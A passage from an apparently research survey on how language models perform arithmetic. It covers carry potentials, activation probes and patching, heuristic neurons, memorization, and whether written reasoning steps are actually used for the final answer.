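where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. At a potential of 1.51 and a noise level of 0.05, an error is practically impossible. Changing 136 to 186 raises the potential to 1.9+0.11=2.01. The carry is now 2 and the answer 701, but the potential is barely above the threshold, so the chance of writing 6 instead of 7 is about 42 per cent.

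To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first error, so that earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. As predicted, the error rate peaked near potentials of 1 and 2 and was low around 1.5. The formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in off-by-one errors, with a fitted noise level of 0.05. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, though the formula fit somewhat less well. For Qwen3-4B, the noise level rose to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a potential of 1.51 leads to an error about 5 per cent of the time. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

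The noisy-rounding account also covers the cases that are difficult for a one-digit lookahead. When two digits add up to 9, the potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the threshold. But an error curve can't show that the model has a continuous carry inside, because any method that estimates the size of the remaining digits imprecisely would make most of its mistakes near whole numbers.

### Trajectories of equal column sum

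For more direct evidence, *The Shape of Addition* maps Qwen3-4B's activations after the last layer, just before the model writes the fifth digit. The map is made with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while keeping neighbouring points together. It has ten regions, one for each digit the model writes, and within each region the points are separated by the incoming carry. Problems whose column sums have the same last digit form a path through neighbouring regions, called an iso-raw-sum trajectory. If that last digit is 1, the path runs from the digit 1 (carry 0) through 2 (carry 1) to 3 (carry 2). The potential increases along these paths, and wrong answers cluster at the crossings between regions.

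The regions are expected, since the model predicts its next digit from this vector. The order along the paths is more informative, and the researchers confirmed it by measuring distances in the full activation space. Probes on the same activations read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6 per cent accuracy and the carry with 96.8 per cent. Rounding down the output of a probe for the potential gave the right carry 92.1 per cent of the time. These results don't show that the model calculates a potential and uses it.

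The only intervention on activations tests one trajectory, for column sums ending in 3. It pushed four final-layer activations along the direction from the average activation for "digit 4, carry 1" to the average for "digit 5, carry 2". The two examples the model had got wrong, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, switched digits after pushes of 0.1 and 0.3. The two it had got right, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, switched only after pushes of about 0.5.

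They interpret this as causal evidence that a carry-like quantity controls the digit. However, the direction also leads from activations that produce a 4 to activations that produce a 5, so pushing along it at the last layer would change the digit even if the activation held no information about the carry. Borderline cases would still switch first. A stronger test would change the potential at layer 24 of 36, where probes can first read the digit, column sum and carry well, because the change would have to pass through later layers to affect the answer.

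The researchers also applied their analysis to small transformers from Quirke and colleagues. A partly trained model had continuous paths between digits and the same peaks in its error rate, while the digits in a fully trained model formed more isolated clusters. This is consistent with the abrupt switch that Quirke and colleagues found, and it suggests that training can turn an imprecise carry into a nearly discrete one.

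### Correcting errors from the activations

The researchers also used the probes to correct Qwen's answers. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another reads the potential. If the digit the model is about to write doesn't fit any plausible carry, the method replaces it. Suppose the model is about to write 7 as the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, and the probes read a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.48. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only plausible carry is 1, so the method writes 6. If the probe read a potential of 1.95 instead, a carry of 2 would also be plausible, and the method would keep the 7.

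The next table compares this consistency check, at a tolerance of 0.1, with a simpler method that uses one probe to read the correct digit directly. Each cell gives the share of correct digits, with the share of completely correct sums in brackets.

| Model and length of operands | Unaided | Consistency check | Direct probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 86.3% (28.1%) | 89.6% (32.4%) | 89.1% (30.0%) |
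| Gemma-3-4B, 10 digits | 72.9% (31.7%) | 84.9% (35.8%) | 85.0% (37.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 93.3% (56.3%) | 94.6% (57.1%) | 95.5% (64.4%) |

In Qwen3-4B, the check corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the correct ones unchanged. With no tolerance, it corrected 44 per cent of the wrong digits but made more correct digits wrong, so overall accuracy was lower.

These gains show that the correct digit is often still decodable when the model writes a wrong one. *The Shape of Addition* describes them as causal validation of its geometry, but the method never changes an activation and only overrides the output with a digit calculated from probe readings. The direct probe, which doesn't assume a carry potential, does about as well or better in two of the three models.

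When the correction used the true carry and the probed column sum, accuracy in Qwen3-4B rose to 96.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent when it used the true column sum and a probed carry. The probed carry is therefore the less reliable reading and limits the correction more. The model itself probably gets the carry wrong too, since 93 per cent of its wrong digits at the fifth position were off by exactly one.

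### Whether models form partial sums

A person would probably add 123+392+136 in two steps, getting 515 first and then 651. The carry potential instead describes adding all three digits in each column at once, so 515 never appears. Neither *The Lookahead Limitation* nor *The Shape of Addition* tests for a partial sum, by intervention or otherwise.

The strongest relevant evidence comes from experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues, which showed that Llama-3-8B doesn't need a partial sum at the position of the second operand. The model could still form one at the last position, after information from all the operands has reached it.

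An intervention would have to distinguish a stored partial sum from its two operands stored separately. It could compare 8+30+25 with 20+18+25, where the first two numbers add up to 38 in each problem. A subspace that holds the partial sum should have the same values in both problems, while one that holds the operands should not. Copying the partial-sum values into a problem with a different partial sum would then show whether the model uses them.

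Partial sums are easier to study when a model writes them down. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes a hand-built transformer that writes out each partial sum and then adds the next operand to it. An experimenter could change a partial sum by editing the text.

### Long sums in frontier models

Larger models make related mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. They tested leading models of 2025, since superseded, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers got longer in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still sometimes skipped the code or miscopied its result.

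Two types of error explained 87.9 per cent of Claude's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's and GPT-5's mistakes were misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted. For example, 555555+123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550+123456=5679006. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was more accurate when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three, so uneven tokens may contribute. Neither the lookahead hypothesis nor noisy rounding predicts misalignment, because both assume that the model adds the right digits. Attention might fetch a digit from the wrong place, but Bie and colleagues studied only the models' answers.

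Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, which occur next to a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The model either carries from a 9 or fails to carry from a 10. About a fifth of columns have such a total. For several models, a simple formula fits these errors well. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability $p$, it adds correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$ when the sum has $n$ close carries. With $p=0.05$ and 15 close carries, typical of numbers with 75 digits, this probability is 46 per cent. The fit was best for Gemma 3 27B, while several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. Some of the models can write intermediate steps before answering, so their errors need not come from a single forward pass.

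Close carries are exactly the cases in which noisy rounding is likely to cause errors. With two operands, a column total of 9 or 10 puts the potential at the next column to the left between 0.9 and 1.1. One-digit lookahead predicts errors in only about half of these cases, those in which the two digits themselves add up to 9. For example, 246+257 and 241+262 both equal 503 and have a potential of 1.03 at the hundreds place, so noisy rounding would be equally likely to fail on both. One-digit lookahead leaves the carry uncertain only for 246+257, where the tens digits add up to 9, because the tens digits of 241+262 add up to 10 and guarantee a carry. Bie and colleagues count both kinds as close carries, so their published figures do not show which account is right.

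## Computation or retrieval of memorized answers

A model that completes "17+25=" with 42 may have calculated the sum or retrieved a memorized answer. A complete table of sums for operands from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries, which is few compared with the 8 billion parameters of Llama-3-8B. The model could store whole answers, so that 17 and 25 together retrieve 42. It could instead run a general algorithm, such as column addition or the Clock, that works the same way for all operands. Or it could combine many partial rules or small tables, such as one that favours answers between 30 and 50 and another that favours answers ending in 2.

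| | Whole answers | General algorithm | Partial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen operands | fail | succeed | succeed where the rules apply |
| Frequency in the training text | common sums do much better | little effect | common patterns do somewhat better |
| Errors | no link to the steps of addition | one step fails, such as a carry | some properties right, others wrong |
| Patching an operand to form an unseen sum | no reliable answer | the new sum | usually the new sum, if the rules cover it |

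Patching one operand distinguishes the three accounts only if the resulting sum is new to the model. If the model has also stored 30+25, replacing 17 with 30 in 17+25 should give 55 under all three. Changing part of the calculation is more informative. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the ones-digit neurons of Llama 3 8B between two sums, about half of the answers combined digits from both results as predicted. Retrieval of whole answers doesn't explain these combinations.

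### Sums that were not in the training data

Several small or fine-tuned models can add pairs of numbers that were not in their training data. Quirke and Barez's five-digit transformer was trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL answered almost all new problems correctly. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 50,000 sums with operands of up to 15 digits. The model then answered 94.4 per cent of new sums in that range correctly. There are about $10^{30}$ possible pairs of operands, so it can't have stored the answers.

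These successes may not extend to larger numbers. The same model was right 0.1 per cent of the time on operands of 16 or 17 digits. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small transformer that solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5+7 perfectly. But it scored 0 per cent on addition and 4.75 per cent on subtraction when the inputs ranged from 0 to 19. Larger models trained on the same task tended to memorize the training data instead.

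A model can also calculate some answers and retrieve others. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tests models on a memorized pair of numbers combined with new operands. It counts a correct sum as generalization and a repetition of the learned pattern as memorization, and reports checkpoints at which both occurred reliably.

Retrieval can also replace parts of a procedure. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic solutions written out step by step in Indonesian. It solved more than 80 per cent of held-out problems. Probing and attention-blocking experiments suggest that the model first learned to follow the written procedure and later began to retrieve intermediate results without the explicit steps.

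### How often a number occurs in the training text

When a model is trained on ordinary text, it is harder to know which sums it has not seen in training. GPT-J's training text is public, so Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could count how often each number appears in it. They tested the model on 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications, with first operands below 100 and second operands from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first operands with its accuracy on the least frequent tenth. They made the same comparison for how often the first operand and the answer appear within five words of each other.

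| Task and number of worked examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Multiplication, 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 82.6 points |
| Addition, 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Addition, 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points | 31.0 points |

The multiplication results look like retrieval, and stored answers would produce the larger gap for operand and answer together. But small and round numbers are more common and also easier to multiply by most methods, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the accuracy difference of more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are almost the same size.

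Frequency could also affect accuracy without any stored answers. If GPT-J encodes rare numbers less precisely, the same algorithm will make more errors with them. But even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the training text, so a lack of examples can hardly be the only reason for the extra errors. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. GPT-J solved most additions, so their addition results fit partial rules or an imprecise algorithm at least as well as a table of answers.

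### Removing weights tied to memorization

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorization from a model and see what else it lost. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorized passage depends on its own few directions of high curvature, so these directions look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts share stay curved.

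To find the flat directions, the experimenters write an MLP weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction in the matrix's inputs, and each $u_i$ is a direction in the gradients at its outputs. $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measure how strong these directions are across the data, and their product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the average curvature of the corresponding component. Merullo and colleagues edited the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

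The model had recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages from its training text, and after the edit it recited 3.4 per cent. Other abilities suffered less:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
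| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage can be very specific. In one word problem, both versions of the model correctly set up the last step as 20+80+160, but the edited version answered 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic therefore depends on the removed weights more than logical reasoning does, but the model kept most of its arithmetic ability after an edit that nearly eliminated recitation. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized the problems or needs rarely used directions for precise calculation. The second explanation doesn't require any stored answers. Few passages in ordinary text contain sums, so even a perfect addition algorithm would have little effect on the average loss, and the loss would look flat with respect to the algorithm's weights. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a specialized component for addition in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where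 28 neurons in one layer write most of the sum.

The edit barely reduced accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced accuracy on company chief executives by 78 per cent. This difference suggests a way to distinguish the explanations. If the model stores sums like facts, the edit should reduce accuracy less on common sums than on rare sums of equal difficulty.

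### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue for the third possibility. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B, on problems such as "226−68=" with operands from 0 to 300 and all four operations. From layer 16 on, MLPs at the last position write the answer, and each MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_n a_n(h)\,v_n.$$

The activation $a_n$ depends on the problem, and the fixed vector $v_n$ raises the scores of certain tokens. So each neuron can act as a small rule that makes certain answers more likely when the operands or the result fit a pattern. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226−68, these include the correct answer, 158, and about 30 other numbers.

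By patching single neurons, the researchers found the 200 most important ones in each of 16 layers, about 1.5 per cent of each layer. They did this separately for each operation. Then they plotted the neurons' activations for all pairs of operands and defined types of rule from the patterns they saw:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | sums from 240 to 270 |
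| Residue | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | certain digits have certain values | differences below 100 that end in 5 |
| Identical operands | both operands are the same | promotes 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | the answer is one of two to four particular numbers | division only |

An automatic procedure matched neurons to these rules. If a rule applies to $k$ problems, the procedure takes the $k$ problems on which the neuron's activation is highest and measures how much they overlap with the problems the rule applies to. For rules about the result, it first multiplies the activation by the score the neuron gives to the correct answer. A neuron matches a rule if the overlap is at least 60 per cent, and it can match several rules. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

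Several rules can identify the answer together even if none of them does so alone. A range of 150 to 180 and a last digit of 8 leave 158, 168 and 178, and a second range of 130 to 160 leaves only 158. In the model, each rule slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit it, without excluding the others, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer. Neurons that respond to a single operand often provide information that later neurons use, rather than promoting answers directly.

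### What the heuristics explain

Two ablation experiments link these neurons to the answers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one rule to zero and tested 100 problems to which the rule applies and 100 to which it doesn't. Accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, generally more than on the others. In the second, they removed the neurons whose rules applied to each problem. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The result also held in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

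It is harder to measure how much of the model's accuracy the heuristics explain. The paper's figure of 96 per cent is for the whole circuit, which includes attention heads and complete MLPs, most of whose neurons have no label. The figure is also based on the correct answer's score as a share of the highest score, rescaled so that removing the whole circuit counts as 0. If the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the model answers wrongly, but the share before rescaling is still 95 per cent. Keeping only the top 200 neurons per layer also preserves most of the score, but those neurons include the 9 per cent that match no rule.

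In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching rules on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. On those problems, the matching neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. Some neurons are inactive on problems their rule should cover, and others promote the right number too weakly.

To see how the heuristics develop, the researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons emerged gradually. At the intermediate checkpoints, neurons that stayed in the final set accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method. However,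 the fully trained Pythia solves only 30 per cent of these additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions, compared with 97 and 96 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A model that learns arithmetic well might develop differently.

### The Kripkean challenge

Rules that apply to particular ranges should stop working outside them, as addition did in Llama-3.2-1B beyond 15 digits. Barman and colleagues connect such failures to a problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called quus:

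$$x\ \mathrm{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A model's success on any finite set of sums is compatible with many rules that give different answers to other sums. If 68 plus 57 wasn't tested, for example, the model could be following a rule that matches addition on every tested sum but gives 5 instead of 125 for that one. Correct answers to held-out sums therefore rule out a table of memorized answers, but they can't establish that the model has learned addition in general.

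Barman and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.2-1B, after ordinary fine-tuning and after a second kind of training. In the second, they added an explicit numerical code to the number tokens and rewarded hidden states that encode magnitude, columns and carries. Linear probes then tried to read last digits at the position where the answer begins, for operands from 0 to 999:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Added numerical training |
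|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first operand | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second operand | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16–17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18–19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the operands' last digits were easy to read, but the sum's last digit could be read only slightly more accurately than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Making the sum's last digit readable did not produce a model that could add numbers of arbitrary length.

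The model must get last digits right to give correct answers, so despite the 12.7 per cent result, it may work them out later or store them in a form that linear probes can't read. Tokenization may also contribute to the result. About half of these pairs have sums of 1,000 or more, and if Llama-3.2 splits numbers like Llama-3.1, the last digit of such a sum belongs to the second answer token, which the model has not yet begun to write. Tokenization can't explain the whole result, because the other sums fit in one token. Barman and colleagues did not intervene on any of these activations.

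A model that fails on longer numbers may still have an addition rule but be unable to line up the digits. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained on operands of up to 20 digits, adding explicit codes for each digit's column raised its accuracy on 23- and 24-digit operands from 0 to 34.2 per cent. These codes help with alignment but don't calculate carries.

Another test gave models the rule for addition. Qwen3-32B had to add two numbers one column at a time and write the operands, carry and partial answer after each step. Its accuracy fell from 90 per cent for 5-digit numbers to 39 per cent for 35-digit numbers. At 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55900+40560, for example, the last state it wrote implied 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. The model must have found that answer without relying on the steps it wrote.

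The philosophical argument applies to any learner with a finite history, including people. Barman and colleagues note that Kripke's solution relies on a community that corrects its members' mistakes. Interventions can test the narrower claim that a given mechanism produces the answers within a given range, but they don't solve the general problem, because researchers can patch only finitely many pairs.

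### Whether heuristics and algorithms are rivals

The two sides have studied some of the same models, including GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in it. The results may differ because the first study used operands up to 99 and the second used operands up to 300, but the two accounts may also describe the same neurons at different levels.

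A neuron whose activation follows the wave $\cos(2\pi(a+b-8)/10)$ is most active when the sum ends in 8. The classification procedure would choose exactly those sums and label the neuron as a perfect pattern rule. In the Clock account, the same neuron is one of many that together represent the sum's position on the period-10 circle. Both descriptions predict the same activations, so labeling the neuron a "heuristic" doesn't show which one is correct.

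Range rules are harder to explain with a single wave. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265. A neuron following this wave would respond most strongly to problems near all three peaks, and only about a third of those problems would fall between 150 and 180, well below the 60 per cent needed for a label. A neuron that responds to one range must therefore combine several waves or include information about magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for GPT-J's neurons includes both lines and waves, so it allows for this in principle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines ranges and residues, using parallel paths for rough size and the last digit.

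Nikankin and colleagues reply that periodic features are only part of the mechanism, since many of the heuristics they found use other features or combine periodic ones. Their example of differences divisible by 8 doesn't fit neatly into the helix, whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The uneven quality of the rules also supports their view, because addition by a single clean algorithm wouldn't depend on which neurons are inactive for a particular pair of operands.

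Supporters of an algorithm can answer that a neuron can respond to differences between 150 and 180 only after earlier components have estimated 226−68. Such neurons may only translate a finished result into token scores, so they show little about how the model obtained it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* strengthens this reply, because it found a subspace for the sum in Llama-3.1-8B after layer 18, before many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled in the closely related Llama-3-8B. In GPT-J, one formula also describes the inputs of many neurons fairly well, which is more order than the word "bag" suggests.

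An intervention on the sum could distinguish between the accounts. If the late neurons all read one shared representation, changing it from 95 to 62 should switch off the rules for 95 and switch on those for 62 together. If each neuron works from the operands instead, many should stay as they were. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the sum's angles changed the answers only when the circles were greatly enlarged, which is consistent with a shared sum alongside other routes to the answer. Recording the labelled neurons during such an edit would show how many of them depend on that sum.

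## Intermediate results in multi-step problems

The problem "a=1+b, b=3+2; a=?" has an intermediate result, b=5, that the prompt doesn't state. A model may work out the 5 as soon as it reads "b=3+2", or only when it writes "b=5" as part of its reasoning. If it has to answer at once, it may compute the answer 6 from 1, 3 and 2 without representing the 5. All three methods give the same answer, so researchers look for the 5 in the activations and test whether the answer depends on it.

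### Probing for b before the model writes it

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read the values of the variables a and b at every token and layer of nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before answering, the models wrote out their reasoning steps (a chain of thought): "a=1+b, b=3+2, b=5, a=1+b, a=1+5, a=6". In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on the prompt read b correctly 50.5 per cent of the time and a 17.9 per cent. During the written reasoning, both figures rose above 97 per cent. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute intermediate results while they write.

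The 50.5 per cent is hard to interpret because the probes may have partly computed the results themselves from the digits in the equations. That would explain why, when the prompt contained an extra equation that the answer didn't need, probes on the prompt read its result almost as well (43.7 per cent) as the result the model did need (47.7 per cent).

The same study also replaced activations with those from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing them at "b=3+2" in Qwen2.5-7B's written reasoning changed the value of b that the model wrote next, but replacing them at the same equation in the prompt had almost no effect. The model could still have calculated b while reading the prompt and then again from the digits repeated in its reasoning.

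### Separating copies, blends and computed results

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that a probe can mislead even when the model only has to copy a digit. The test uses minimal pairs, with ten versions of each word problem that are identical except for one token, a digit. Subtracting the average activation of the ten versions removes what they have in common, and a probe is then used to try to read the digit from what remains.

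At the last token of the prompt, the minimal-pair probe was right 92 to 97 per cent of the time in Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" model that runs the same layers up to four times. It averaged 79 to 88 per cent in Ouro-2.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12 to 27 per cent of the time, and no more than 52 per cent after training on 45,000 questions. The activation does contain the digit, but changing the digit alters the activation far less than changing the question does, so a failed probe doesn't show that a value is absent. The minimal-pair probe could also read a number in an irrelevant sentence about park benches, so a successful probe for b may be using traces of the 3 and the 2.

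Shalev Merin therefore compares three explanations for a readable intermediate result:

- The activation holds separate copies of the inputs. A linear probe on such an activation can do no better than the same probe given the digits directly, so that accuracy is the ceiling for copies.
- The activation holds a blend, some arbitrary function of both inputs. A probe may then beat the ceiling, but it may read 3−2 as easily as 3+2.
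- The activation holds the computed result. Changing the operation in the prompt from plus to minus should then change which result it holds.

The test for the third explanation first removes the copies from the activations. It then measures the share $V$ of the remaining variation that the sum and the difference explain, in problems that need the sum (+) and in problems that need the difference (−):

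$$I=\tfrac12\Big[\big(V^{+}_{\text{sum}}-V^{+}_{\text{diff}}\big)+\big(V^{-}_{\text{diff}}-V^{-}_{\text{sum}}\big)\Big].$$

If a model favoured sums in every problem, the first bracket would rise, the second would fall by the same amount, and $I$ would stay at zero. A model counts as following the operation only if both brackets are positive and $I$ is at least 30 per cent of the average share that the needed result explains. In 420 simulated blends, $I$ reached at most 19 per cent of that average.

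To test whether the model uses the intermediate result, researchers also replaced the activations in the result's subspace with those from another problem, after removing from the subspace any directions that also carry copies of the inputs. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the intermediate result b this way just before the model wrote it produced the other problem's b in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with none for a random subspace.

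That success is unsurprising because b was the next token. A harder check used the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", for which the model never writes the country. Patching the country's subspace at the city's name made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country at least 92 per cent of the time from layer 12 on, but patching the subspace there had no effect. The test can therefore find an unwritten value that a model uses, at least when the signal is strong.

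### An unwritten total in Ouro-1.4B

Ouro-1.4B answered two-step word problems. In one, a girl has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend and then uses 13. The answer is 47, and the model never writes the intermediate total, 60. In half of the main test problems, the friend takes stickers away instead.

Just before the last digit of the answer, in problems that needed the sum, the sum explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4 per cent. In problems that needed the difference, the shares were 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. This gives an $I$ of 0.45 per cent, about 63 per cent of the average share for the needed result, so the signal depends on which operation the problem needs. The signal is very small, however, and it could also come from the finished answer, since adding 13 back to that answer gives 60. No probe can distinguish the two sources.

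Patching the signal changed the answer in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random subspace and 91 per cent for the answer's own subspace. Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses the signal. The model also showed no clear sign of a running total at the end of the sentence about the friend, before it had read the 13. Replacing every activation in the rest of that sentence left the answer unchanged, while replacing the activation at the friend's number changed it in 91 per cent of pairs.

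### The re-test in Qwen2.5-7B

On Kudo and colleagues' problems, the results depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning. When it does, an ordinary probe on the prompt recovers b 64 per cent of the time, more often than in the original study. The model combines the digits more than copying alone could explain, but the operation test is inconclusive.

In a shorter format, the model writes only "b=5, a=6". Replacing the whole activation at the end of "b=3+2" changed the written b in 96 per cent of pairs, and replacing only the directions for the copied digit, here the 2, also changed it in 96 per cent. Replacing the directions for b, with the copy removed, changed it in 2 per cent, so the model takes mostly the 2 from that position. If the copy had been left in, the last figure would have been 30 per cent, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had already computed b at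 that position.

The more informative experiment made the model answer directly. It used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of b, such as these:

- Base: a=1+b, b=3+2, so b is 5 and a is 6.
- Source: a=2+b, b=2+2, so b is 4 and a is 6.

Five tokens lie between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model passes b's value of 5 through any of these tokens, replacing all five activations at every layer with those from the other prompt in the pair should change b to 4 and the answer to 1+4=5. If the model instead passes the finished answer through them, the answer should stay 6, because both prompts have that answer. A second set of pairs therefore kept the 1 the same and let the answers differ. Each cell of the table shows how often the predicted answer appeared, first for pairs that differ in the first digit of b's equation, then for pairs that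 differ in the second digit.

| Activations replaced | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the digit that differs | 90%, 88% | 99.8%, 99.9% |
| At all five tokens in between | 0.3%, 0.2% | 8.1%, 8.3% |

So Qwen2.5-7B doesn't carry b on its own beyond b's equation. It reads the digits from their own positions, and it does so late, since replacing them still has an effect up to layer 23 of 28. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about b. Their probe could not have established that conclusion, because an ordinary probe recovers b up to 58 per cent of the time at the last token of the question, even though replacing the whole activation there hardly ever changes the answer.

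The 8 per cent falls between the limits set in advance for a positive and a negative result, so the model may weakly carry the answer, or b together with the 1, before the last position. Most of this effect comes from the "=" just before the answer, since replacing the activation there alone gave the predicted answer in 5.8 and 5.4 per cent of pairs. The experiments can't show whether the model forms b as a separate step at the end or looks up the answer from all three digits at once. They cover one of the nine models and one type of problem.

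### Copying from written reasoning

Once a model has written its reasoning, it may not need to calculate anything to give the final answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Liu took reasoning that had led each model to a correct answer, altered it, and had the model complete only the answer. The groups of problems vary slightly between rows:

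| Reasoning before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Every number wrong except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Every number wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps right, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps right, text cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No reasoning | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

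Wrong steps did almost no harm as long as the text contained the right answer. Correct steps helped when the text stopped before the answer, but not when it ended in a wrong number. In that case, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number more than 90 per cent of the time. They did so even on problems they could solve from the shortened text, most of which needed only one more operation.

The order of the steps mattered mainly because it determined which number came last. When Liu shuffled the steps, Qwen kept 68 per cent of the benefit of written reasoning and Llama kept 83 per cent. Shuffling all the steps except the answer step, which stayed at the end, recovered 99 per cent of the lost benefit in Qwen and 93 per cent in Llama. Wording also had an effect. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen copied the wrong number 89 per cent of the time if it was written as "the answer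 is X", but 21 per cent if it was written as "Note: X".

When the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their reasoning at least 96 per cent of the time, and at least 90 per cent of the time when that answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence, because a model that calculated carefully and then restated its result would show the same match. Liu's experiments concern only that restatement, so the models may still have done real arithmetic when they wrote the steps.

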